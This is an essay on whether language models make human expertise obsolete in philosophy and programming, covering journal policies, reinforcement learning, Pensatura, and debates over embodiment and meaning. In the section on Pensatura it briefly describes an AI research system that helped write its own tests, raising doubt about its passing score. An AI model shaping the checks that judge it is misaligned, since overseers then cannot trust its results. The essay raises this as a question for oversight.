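# Does AI make human expertise obsolete in philosophy and programming? The arguments and the evidence

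## What it would mean for expertise to become obsolete

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on a great deal of text and produces text or computer code in reply to a prompt. By late 2026 such models write philosophy papers and working software, and people in both fields disagree about what is left for human experts to do. Jonathan Weisberg, a Toronto philosopher who co-founded the journal *Ergo*, thinks that AI with a little human guidance can produce the kind of paper that makes up "95% of what we publish" in a few hours. Weinberg (2026) quoted that remark in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, on the profession's news site Daily Nous, and answered that as far as he knows AI does not yet produce excellent philosophy. Programmers are similarly divided. Geudens (2026), in *We are programming minds now*, has no doubt that programmers in the traditional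 sense will soon be obsolete, though he expects programming to survive as a very different task. Ewerlöf (2026), who builds AI systems, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that code is a by-product of reaching clarity about a problem, and that nobody can hand that understanding to a machine.

Both sides of this dispute agree that people use AI in philosophy and programming. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran AI-detection software over 11,954 philosophy papers published between 2021 and 2026 and got the 12% figure for the latest year. In programming, Shah and Oram (2026), in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?*, report that AI use is now so common that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, complain of the burden. The two sides often argue about different things because "expertise" and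 "obsolete" can each mean several things.

### The four jobs of an expert

Expert judgement is the trained ability to produce good work in a field, tell good work from bad, and choose what is worth doing. Experts are also responsible for the result, and this responsibility comes more from their position than from their skill. A philosopher's name goes on the paper, and a programmer is called when the payment system fails at night.

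A paper from August 2026 shows these jobs divided between a person and an AI. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein described how he made it. He chose the problem by supplying the thesis, judged the work by correcting errors and approving each draft, and answers for it as the only listed author. Claude did most of the producing, though Goldstein edited some of the prose and developed some of the arguments. He compared himself to a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student, and in fields that work this way nobody thinks the supervisor is redundant because the student wrote the draft.

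In *The gentle obsolescence*, the newsletter writer benn gives a reason to think machines may take over more than production. Coding programs have a "planning mode", in which the software asks the user questions before it builds anything. A user who wants a personal website gets a set of options for the layout, the greeting and the colours. benn found that these included good options he had not thought of, and that he rarely has better ideas than Claude. This is one man's impression, not a test, but if he is right about his own case, choosing what to build is no safer from machines than building it.

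Answering for the result is different, because institutions decide who may do it. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* ruled in October that AI cannot be an author and that authors take responsibility for everything in a manuscript. Under the same policy (BJPS 2026), editors are liable to reject papers in which AI generated the arguments or examples. Udo Schuklenk, a philosopher writing as a journal editor, would drop that second restriction. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) argues that a named guarantor becomes accountable by submitting the text, and that editors should not concern themselves with who composed it. Both approaches keep a human name on the work, but a guarantor who cannot judge the work can take the blame for an error without being able to prevent it.

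### Three meanings of "obsolete"

Expertise could become obsolete in three senses. The plainest is *replacement*, where the machine alone does the work as well as the expert. In the second, the expert no longer *complements* the machine, so the two together do no better than the machine alone. The third concerns the profession, which becomes obsolete when nobody pays for experts or trains new ones.

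An expert may still add something even when a program does better alone. Suppose a program finds 90 of the 100 faults in a piece of software and an expert finds 80. If six of the expert's 80 are among the ten that the program missed, the two together find 96. The expert adds nothing only if they miss all ten as well. The pair can even do worse than the program alone, if the expert overrules it where it was right. An expert who still improves the product may also lose their job, because a company might decide that finding six more faults is not worth a salary.

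Chess is the standard example of human expertise surviving after machines surpassed it. Computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, and a grandmaster's advice would do little to improve an engine's moves. Yet children still train for years to become grandmasters, and the best ones earn a living at it. Some players even got better because of the machines. The philosopher Butterfill quotes the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who said in February 2025 that programs like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, made players understand the game much better. Carlsen said he had perhaps the best stretch of his career after AlphaZero because he grasped the new ideas better than his rivals.

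I don't think programmers should take much comfort from the chess evidence alone, because demand for human chess players comes partly from people who pay to watch them play.

A bank that needs a payment system doesn't care who wrote the code. Philosophy is somewhere in between. The BJPS policy is based on the view that philosophy is done "by persons, for persons", and on that view readers care who is thinking.

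In programming, *一个程序员的自白* ("A Programmer's Confession"), published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), retells a Hacker News post by a programmer with ten years' experience, much of it in payment systems. Because of that experience, a financial company gave him an old online payment system to rebuild. He wrote the first design document almost without AI, and his manager told him that he was too slow and should use it more. When he did, he found that the models could already put together the points that go into designing such a system, including how to make sure that a repeated request does not charge a customer twice. He had thought of this as the hardest part of the job, requiring years of practice, and he now felt that AI was close to replacing his design knowledge. But the models still needed some steering, he still had the job, and the company required him to review and take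 responsibility for every line of code that went live. This single anonymous account illustrates that expertise can approach obsolescence in one sense but not in others, but it cannot show how often that happens.

The philosophy profession can protect itself with rules. Later in August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the policy's rationale is that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are few other ways to do the second. That reason would hold even if Claude wrote better papers than any philosopher. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards philosophy prizes, will keep its traditional prize in philosophy of mind and add a one-time pilot prize for essays that may use AI, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Sanders Foundation Adds New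 Prize for 2027*. Neither decision shows whether AI has replaced human expertise in philosophy. The Goldstein article doesn't show this either. According to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal published it partly to start a debate, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it was as good as an expert's.

### How the models got their skills

A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given a passage, it uses them to compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The first stage of training shifts the weights so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers run this over a large part of the public internet, along with books and code. To predict such text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and the usual moves of an argument. The payments engineer explained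 his own shock by saying that what had taken him years to learn was in technical documentation and blog posts, which were training data.

Next comes *reinforcement learning*, which means training by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, a procedure scores each one, and the weights shift so that the successful attempts become more likely. In the simplest version, the shift for each attempt is proportional to

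(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *b* is the average reward over all attempts at that task, *p* is the probability that the model gave to producing that attempt, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. Say the model writes eight programs for one task and two of them work. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Each working program gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. Over a great many tasks, the model comes to favour whatever steps tend to end in success, including steps that no human wrote down for it to copy.

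The remaining ingredient is tools. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs code, reads the output or error message, changes something and tries again. This lets the model recover from its mistakes. It works especially well for programming because running a faulty program often reveals the error immediately.

The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They can carry out long programming jobs as agents and do original work in mathematics and science. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

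### Checkable and uncheckable questions

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and philosophy and programming differ most in how easily answers can be scored. A *checkable question* is one whose answer an accepted procedure can confirm. To check a function that sorts a list, for example, a developer can prepare a few hundred lists, run the function on each and compare the results with the correctly sorted lists. The check takes almost no computing time and no human review, so it can run on millions of attempts.

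There is no comparable way to check an answer to the question of whether it is ever right to lie to a dying friend. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, the software designer Matuschak says that translating a program from one programming language to another has an objectively right answer, so a model that gets it wrong is just not good enough yet. He considers software design and public policy ill-defined, because people often find out what they want only by doing the task. In moral philosophy, he thinks, the answers are "necessarily personal". Many moral philosophers would reject that last claim, since they believe that moral questions have true answers. But even if they are right, training cannot reward a model for giving true answers without an agreed way to confirm them.

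Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that there never will be such agreement, because every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia. One commenter on his piece called this a selection effect, because questions leave philosophy once people learn how to settle them, as the question of whether matter consists of atoms did. Another replied that philosophers do accumulate results, namely knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Both replies seem right, but they do not help much with training, because a developer cannot use a reward that takes centuries to arrive.

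Software can check some parts of philosophy, such as whether an argument is valid. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system meant to answer philosophical questions for people with decisions to make. Its prototype uses Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof. Suppose someone argues that whatever writes a good philosophy paper understands philosophy, that Claude has written a good philosophy paper, and that Claude therefore understands philosophy. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the first premise is true, and that is the premise a philosopher would dispute. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, accordingly asks philosophers to help work out under what conditions such a system would count as a success. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University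 of Singapore faced the same problem when they set up a competition for mainly AI-generated essays, and Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* explains that they recruited a panel of philosophers as judges. Developers can train models on ratings like these, from people or from other models, but the quality of the training reward then depends on how well the rater judges philosophy.

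Code also has qualities that tests cannot check. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, which argues against the habit of no longer reading code, the programmer Nedelcu (2026) points out that nobody has a good measure of how well a program is organised. Bad organisation shows up months or years later, when changing one part breaks another. Experienced engineers notice it earlier, he says, through an intuition that they built by fixing failures and cannot turn into a list of rules. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, skill that its holder cannot fully put into words. A test can show that a payment system charges the right amount today, but not that a new employee will be able to change the system safely in two years.

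## The case that AI is replacing expert work in philosophy and programming

The people who say most plainly that AI is replacing experts are often experts describing their own work. Weisberg, quoted by Weinberg, says he built his career on the skill of producing philosophy papers and "honed it for decades", and that a computer can now do the same work in a hundredth of the time. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has stopped writing code by hand. Clay was an academic philosopher before he moved into the AI industry and began building Pensatura. All three know what skilled work in their field involves, so their testimony deserves weight, though Cherny and Clay are also talking about their own products.

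### Producing a publishable paper

Weisberg suspects that the human guidance behind his 95% figure will soon be unnecessary, or already is. *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* (Downes, 2026), a commentary named after Weisberg's essay, quotes him as saying that AI in some ways does "better work than I ever could". None of this depresses Weisberg. He complains that journals make him wait years after understanding an idea before his dean rewards him for it. He thinks that if AI puts an end to journals, philosophers can still read, think, write and share their work.

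He has mixed interests. He says a skill he spent decades acquiring is worthless, and people rarely say that for gain. But he also dislikes the journal system, and AI gives him a reason to get rid of it.

A blog post, News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), calls the 95% estimate hyperbole. Much of philosophy concerns its own history, and historians find out what Descartes thought by reading what he wrote. A model's output reflects its training text as a whole, and nothing in its design ensures that it gets exact wording right. That objection is weaker for an agent that can open an edition of Descartes and check each quotation. Still, the figure is one man's estimate, and historians of philosophy have some reason to think it doesn't cover their work.

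If the estimate is right, it matters who guides the model. Suppose a model writes ten drafts on a topic and two are worth publishing. Weisberg could probably pick out the two in an afternoon. A first-year student who can't tell them from the other eight and submits one at random has a one-in-five chance of submitting a good one. In this example, AI has replaced the expert in writing the paper but not in recognising a good one. To replace Weisberg altogether, the model would also have to choose well among its own drafts, and his experience of writing with it doesn't settle whether it can.

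The journals' own standards are another weak point in the inference. Seth Lazar, who edits a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, says that AI can now "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning write one from a single prompt (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *New*). Lazar's remark and Weisberg's 95% figure can both be true if referees often accept papers that are only superficially plausible, and Weisberg himself complains of "maddeningly lazy referees". Philosophers have also already seen referee reports written by AI (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*). The philosopher Eric Schliesser expects this to continue until language models edit, referee and summarise all professional philosophy and are effectively its only readers. Acceptance by a journal would then show very little about a paper's quality.

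The other 5% of works change what everybody else writes about. If most of the value of philosophy lies in those, a machine that matches the rest has taken over most of the writing but little of the progress. That is unlikely to reassure most working philosophers, who write the 95%. A university that pays somebody to produce two ordinary papers a year may well question the expense.

Wes Pegden, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon, has proposed a different way to show skill, called a "deep talk". The speaker presents a paper, whoever wrote it, and must be ready to reconstruct any detail of its proof on the spot without help. Pegden says, for example, that nobody could yet give a deep talk on a document that contains the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Weinberg doubts that philosophers would find such talks a good enough measure of their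 own abilities, but he offers no alternative.

### Testing theories at scale

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a case for AI that doesn't depend on whether it writes good papers, which he thinks it usually doesn't. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he describes recently reviewing a computer science paper, clearly written by AI, that overemphasized negligible details and left important information to the appendices. He also says that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and that there is no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

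He is optimistic because answers in one area of philosophy depend on answers in others. For example, someone who holds that a statue and the clay it is made of are two different things needs to explain how a word can refer to the statue and not to the clay. That question belongs to the philosophy of language, which someone working on the statue problem may never have studied.

The number of such connections grows quickly. Among 200 published theories there are 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million combinations of three. A philosopher who checked one pair for a conflict every working day would need about 80 years to check all the pairs. Strohmaier proposes that AI agents pick out the relevant statements from different debates, translate the theories into formal logic, and use software to search for *counterexamples*, cases where a theory gives an unacceptable answer.

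A small example from decision theory shows what the search involves. Take the principle that a person should prefer whichever option turns out better in most of the possible cases. A program could test it on three options and three equally likely cases, trying every arrangement of the payoffs 1, 2 and 3. It would soon reach this one:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
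| Option B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Option C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A in cases 1 and 2, C beats B in cases 1 and 3, and A beats C in cases 2 and 3. A person who follows the principle would therefore swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. If each swap costs a pound, they end up back with A and three pounds poorer.

Strohmaier argues that the program needs no deep insight to find this. He thinks the limited inventiveness AI has already shown, for instance in finding a new algorithm for multiplying matrices, is enough for trying out formalisations and testing them. He considers the most promising areas to be decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics (which states claims about what exists as precise axioms) and formal epistemology (which treats belief mathematically). In other areas, he expects AI to go through thousands of possible replies and work out which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium", roughly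 a set of views that survives the objections to it. He thinks there is always another counterexample to consider, so spending more on computing gives better results and philosophy becomes capital-intensive.

The returns probably would not keep coming at that rate. The table above refutes the principle only if preferences must not run in a circle, and a few philosophers accept that they can. More computing will find more tables like it without settling that disagreement. Formalising a theory also involves some interpretation. When a program finds a counterexample to the formal version, the theory's author can reply that this version isn't what they meant, and somebody has to judge who is right. The method might produce thousands of apparent conflicts from 19,900 pairs, and an expert would be useful for deciding which ones matter. But a philosopher with a sorted list of conflicts would still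 work very differently from one who reads papers one at a time.

### How Pensatura works

Clay and Ontiveros want Pensatura to return a justified answer, not just a sorted list. It currently handles questions about AI research. In Clay's example, an AI laboratory has a research system that helped to write its own tests, and must decide how much authority the system should have. The laboratory has to judge how far a passing score should count in the system's favour.

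Pensatura divides the work among many AI tasks, some of which investigate sources. When the system interprets an author, it keeps the source and any rival readings with the interpretation. It also labels improvements to an argument so that nobody mistakes them for what the author wrote.

Other tasks involve building arguments, each of which lists its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. In the laboratory's case, the premises might be that the system passed its evaluation and that it helped write the evaluation. The conclusion might be that the laboratory should give the system less authority than its score suggests. The support claim would then be that a system's part in writing its own test makes the result weaker evidence. Stating this claim separately makes it easier for a critic to accept both premises and dispute only the support claim, for example because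 outside researchers had checked the test.

Further tasks examine objections like that one. Where an argument has a formal version, Lean checks it. The prototype also has what Clay and Ontiveros call "machinery for probabilistic assessment", which is useful because an argument can be weak even when each of its premises is likely to be true. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

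Finally, the system assembles an overall answer and stores all the work behind it, so that later inquiries can use, challenge or extend it. Human philosophers already do this through books and journals, but the system's record would show exactly which conclusions need rethinking when a premise fails.

Clay has changed his mind about how soon AI could do philosophy itself. *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, which he wrote with Ontiveros when GPT-4 was new, discussed AI only as a set of tools that would recommend reading, summarise debates, relate positions to one another, imitate a philosopher such as Philippa Foot, translate arguments into logic and reason through their consequences. They expected the effect on philosophy to be comparable to that of writing, but set aside any system that would itself do philosophy. Clay now says that they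 were "not bullish enough".

Clay's evidence for the quality of Pensatura's philosophy is mostly his own impression. He finds the prototype more impressive than he imagined in 2019, when he first got access to GPT-2, an early language model. He says the system uses around 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and expects it to use hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. These figures measure effort and cost, not the quality of the answers. Clay also benefits if they sound impressive, since he is seeking academic and commercial funding. Weinberg, who hosted Clay's article, doubts the idea that philosophy is a supply of answers, but says the system will be a philosophically important piece of technology if it comes close to working.

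### The analogy with human evolution

A system can store arguments neatly without reaching true conclusions. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, gives a general reason to think that a machine could reach them.

The argument begins with things that people know although no test could confirm them, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false traces of a past. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophers have learned harder things too, such as that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held that a statement about the world means nothing unless experience could in principle verify it.) Evolution favored general intelligence because it helped people reproduce, and philosophical ability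 was a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build systems that think clearly about important subjects. If evolution gave people some philosophical knowledge indirectly, this more direct process should eventually give machines more.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs will likely at least come closer to those answers than humans do. They rank existing models above most undergraduates but below PhD students, so the essay supports the claim that AI will replace experts at some unstated future date, not that it is replacing them now.

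They consider the objection that evolution may have given people something machines lack. Perhaps a being that has never felt pain cannot see why pain is bad. They reply that models learn human intuitions from human writing and already classify pointless, intense pain as bad. If consciousness turned out to be necessary, developers could try to build conscious AIs. They are less sure about another worry, that careful reasoning may only make a person's beliefs consistent. Someone who starts from the wrong intuitions could then reason perfectly and still be wrong.

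The analogy is a good reply to the claim that a machine could never learn what it cannot verify, because people seem to have done so. It is a weaker reason to expect machines to overtake people, because a model trained on philosophers' ratings would learn the raters' mistakes along with their insights. Bentham's Bulldog proposes some training schemes meant to avoid this, but doesn't claim they are certain to work.

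The analogy also depends on people having philosophical knowledge. Where philosophers have disagreed for centuries, at least one side lacks it. A machine with a better version of the same faculty might resolve the disagreement, or might only produce better arguments for each side.

### Programming without writing code

The claims about programming are bolder and come with dates. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. In the Forum's transcript, he introduces the forecast with "I don't know". Later reports were less careful. For example, *The End of the Coder?* in Communications of the ACM describes him as predicting models that could perform "all software engineering tasks". Amodei's evidence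 was that some Anthropic engineers had told him they no longer wrote code, but let the model write it, edited the result and did "the things around it".

Cherny is the best-known of these engineers. In February he said he had not edited a line by hand since November, according to Munis (2026) in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*. By June it had been about eight months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that Cherny had been managing a few hundred agents on the morning of his talk, and that on some days he manages tens of thousands. In most Claude Code sessions, he said, another copy of Claude writes the prompts. On many mornings he wakes up to changes that Claude has thought of, written and tested without being asked.

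Communications of the ACM quotes Matt Shumer, co-founder of the AI company Otherside AI, as saying that he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He says he describes what he wants in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work, "done better than I would have done it myself".

All three men make money from AI. Cherny runs the product he praises, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in 2026 when he and Amodei made these forecasts. But some people who don't sell AI also think the job has changed. Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 software developers for a *New York Times Magazine* article about the end of programming as people know it. Willison (2026), an independent programmer and one of those interviewed, thinks the article accurately describes what is happening in the industry. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex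 and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reports that engineers at major technology companies say they have stopped writing code.

These people have stopped typing code, but Cherny said in February that he still checked it, because somebody had to make sure that it was correct and safe. In an interview for Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said that coding was solved "for the kinds of coding that I do". His programs are small and fairly new. He said the model still makes mistakes in the large, complicated programs that customers such as NASA maintain. He also agreed with critics who say that engineering takes judgement and taste, which agents can still lack.

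His forecasts support the replacement case better than his description of the present does. He told his February interviewer that engineers still have to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". He expects the title "software engineer" to start giving way to "builder". But he also predicts that 100 times more people will make software, since designers and managers on his own team now produce code.

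Anthropic's favourite example of AI's speed suggests that AI complements expertise more than it replaces it. The developer Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language. Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year, and Sumner took six days. But Lichtenberg points out that Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone else. The example would show replacement only if someone who had never seen Bun had got the same result.

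### Arguing from past speed

Amodei's forecast, like Cherny's, depends on recent progress continuing, and people who discounted that progress have often been wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* cites an early 2023 article in which Matt Welsh described programmers as dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. He believed AI systems would one day write most software. Three years later, Claude was writing all of Claude Code. Clay, an enthusiast, also underestimated the pace.

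Even so, the result of an extrapolation depends heavily on the measure. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year, from 100 million dollars in 2023 to 10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach 1 trillion dollars in 2027 and 10 trillion, about a third of annual US output, in 2028. Amodei himself said it would be crazy if the curve literally continued. Anthropic has also reported that its code output grew about eightfold over its 2021–2025 level, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures volume.

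There is a simple formula for how much a faster tool speeds up a whole job. It comes from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If the tool affects a share *f* of the work and makes that share *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Cherny says that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his day. With *f* = 0.5, even an infinitely fast code-writer would at most double his output, because talking to users, planning and debugging would take as long as before. If AI also took over most of those tasks, so that *f* = 0.9, the limit would rise to tenfold. The forecast that AI will do the whole job therefore depends mainly on progress in the parts other than typing.

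Cherny thinks that these parts are being automated one after another. Once Claude Code was writing the code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, so Anthropic set up teams of Claude instances to review it. He says that they catch "pretty much every bug", though a human still approved the changes in June. Claude has since started working on maintenance and security too. This is good evidence that the automated share keeps growing at one company, whose staff know the tool better than anyone, but it doesn't show when the share will reach 100%.

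People also tend to adopt a technology well after it becomes capable. Cherny compares AI to the tractor, which he dates to the 1890s, and says American farms did not have more tractors than horses until the 1960s. He expects people to adopt AI much faster, but he sees obstacles similar to the one farmers faced when they had to wait for tractors that could handle corn as well as wheat.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and sat beside Amodei at Davos, doubted that AI would advance as fast in all other work as it has in programming. One reason he gave was that code is easy to check. Another was that coming up with the question or the theory in the first place is "much much harder", and AI might still lack one or two ingredients for it. He thought it possible that machines would get there, and his estimate differed from Amodei's by a few years. But if he is right about the difficulty,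 we can't infer much from the last three years of progress in programming about how soon AI will choose good problems in philosophy.

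## The case that machines cannot do serious philosophy

Hassabis thinks that machines may still lack an ingredient or two for coming up with good theories, and that they could well acquire them. Some philosophers think better performance would not close the gap, because a machine has no body and no outlook, or cannot mean what it writes. This dispute is older than language models, and the way those models learn has already resolved part of it.

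### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, spent decades criticising AI research, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Programmers at the time gave computers their abilities by writing rules, and some later interviewed doctors and engineers to find out which rules experts use. Dreyfus thought experts mostly don't use any. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver changes gear when the engine sounds right, and often couldn't say how fast the car was going. If a computer can only follow rules that somebody has written, and expert skill isn't a matter of following rules, then no computer can have expert skill.

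The premise about computers no longer holds. Language models are neural networks, which learn tasks from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The computer still follows exact instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of those instructions is about gears or arguments. Dreyfus was largely right about human experts, which helps explain why training on examples succeeded where writing rules had failed.

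Dreyfus also considered networks that learn, in the 1992 edition of his book. He pointed out that any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and thought that a network would pick the human way only if it shared human needs and desires and had a body like ours. One reader of Kaufman's post on AI enthusiasm complains that nobody has answered Dreyfus's criticisms.

Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. A rule that matched every verb to the nearest noun would have fitted all of that text. Yet in new sentences, the models matched verbs to the right subjects even when many words came between them. They generalised as English speakers do, despite having no body. But grammar is very different from judging cruelty or beauty, and philosophers who argue that having a body matters now focus on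 those judgments.

### Value, beauty and the body

Kaufman argues that statistical software cannot help a philosopher understand beauty, value, obligation or virtue, because these "all presume human feelings, sentiments and perceptions" and the software has none. Luka Zurkic argues more broadly, in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, that computers cannot think about any subject. He follows the philosopher Alva Noë, who traces language, goals and consciousness back to disturbance, meaning the world getting in the way of a creature that cares about something. Zurkic reasons that nothing can disturb a computer because it has no concerns of its own.

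Andreas Matthias replies on the same page that people have put their experience of having a body into words, and that a model can get a working understanding of bodies by training on those words. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how bright red bedroom walls would feel and what they might do to his sleep. It answered that red can feel energising and may raise the heart rate, and suggested red pillows instead. This is a weak test, since the same advice could have come from any decorating magazine. Matthias doesn't think the model really understands, but he thinks a pretence of understanding that stands up to examination is as good in practice.

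Human philosophers also write about things they have never experienced. Men write about the ethics of pregnancy, and people who have never fought write about war. They rely on what others tell them, and few readers think this disqualifies them. Kaufman could answer that these writers have felt some fear and pain and can build on that, whereas a model has no such experience to build on.

But Kaufman's own premise weakens that answer. If obligation depends on human responses, then working out what a person owes a dying friend partly means finding out how people respond to such cases when they think them through. A system that predicted those responses accurately would be useful to a philosopher whether or not it felt anything, as a thermometer is useful without feeling cold. It would be least useful for experiences that nobody has had yet. If people learn to delete their own memories, a model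 will have nothing to learn from until someone has done it and described the experience, and philosophers who haven't done it will depend on those descriptions too.

But if obligation does not depend on human responses, as many moral philosophers believe, then feeling is one way of finding out about it, and Kaufman would need a further argument that it is the only way.

His claim also covers only part of philosophy. He says that "many" philosophical topics involve human responses, and he names four. But whether a statue and its clay are two things, or what a probability is, are questions that do not obviously involve human responses. Zurkic's claim covers all of philosophy, but it depends on Noë's theory of where thought comes from, which Zurkic does little to defend against someone who doubts it.

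### Words without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models produce has no literal meaning. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. This argument comes from the philosophy of language and would apply to logic as much as to ethics.

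Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with cases like this one. Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they take her to mean that, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand something else.

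They then extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. Any string of sounds could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a speaker to one language in particular. A Canadian who says there is something in the boot is talking about footwear, while a British driver who says the same is probably talking about a car. Neither has to think about what the word means, because it is enough that a thought about footwear, or about the car, makes the speaker say it.

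On their account, language models have no such thoughts. The software first turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can be trained on protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in its design identifies its input as language.

The point about the vector holds only for the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that the starting vector is generic and that each layer of the network then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words. After many layers, the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves will differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. The model also uses the information in these internal states. When researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model got worse at choosing the right verb. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that people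 could still interpret those vectors in endless ways. But the same is true of patterns of firing in Sita's brain, and they don't doubt that she means something.

Other philosophers dispute the premise about intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine a woman, Lucy, who first learns of Peano by reading on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Gödel proved it. She still refers to Peano, though she knows nothing true about him, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models pick up words from human text in the same way, and that the words keep their reference.

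This reply builds on Saul Kripke's theory of names, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer it with a condition from that theory. A person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Lucy meets this condition without noticing, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can meet it at all. Millière and Buckner collect several ways around the condition. Koch argues that developers build models to continue past usage, so the design takes the place of Lucy's intention. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough. Who is right depends on the correct theory of reference, which experiments on chatbots will not settle.

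Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. They think models pass on meaning in a similar way, because a model's output depends on whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the weights cannot depend on meaning. But it is hard to see how such a community could exist, because what people mean affects what they write. For example, if "bat" meant a kettle, it would appear near "tea" and "boil".

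Even if the argument is sound, a reader may not need the machine to mean anything by its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from chatbots. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out an English sentence. A passer-by can find what they call *ersatz meaning* in the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Someone could find an argument against free will in a chatbot's output in the same way, see that its conclusion follows, and have their own good reasons to accept its premises. Some mathematicians already read machine output roughly like this. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on the proofs that OpenAI released in October. She found them so badly written that nobody could read them without an AI's help, but said that "of course there's a lot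 for us to learn from the aliens".

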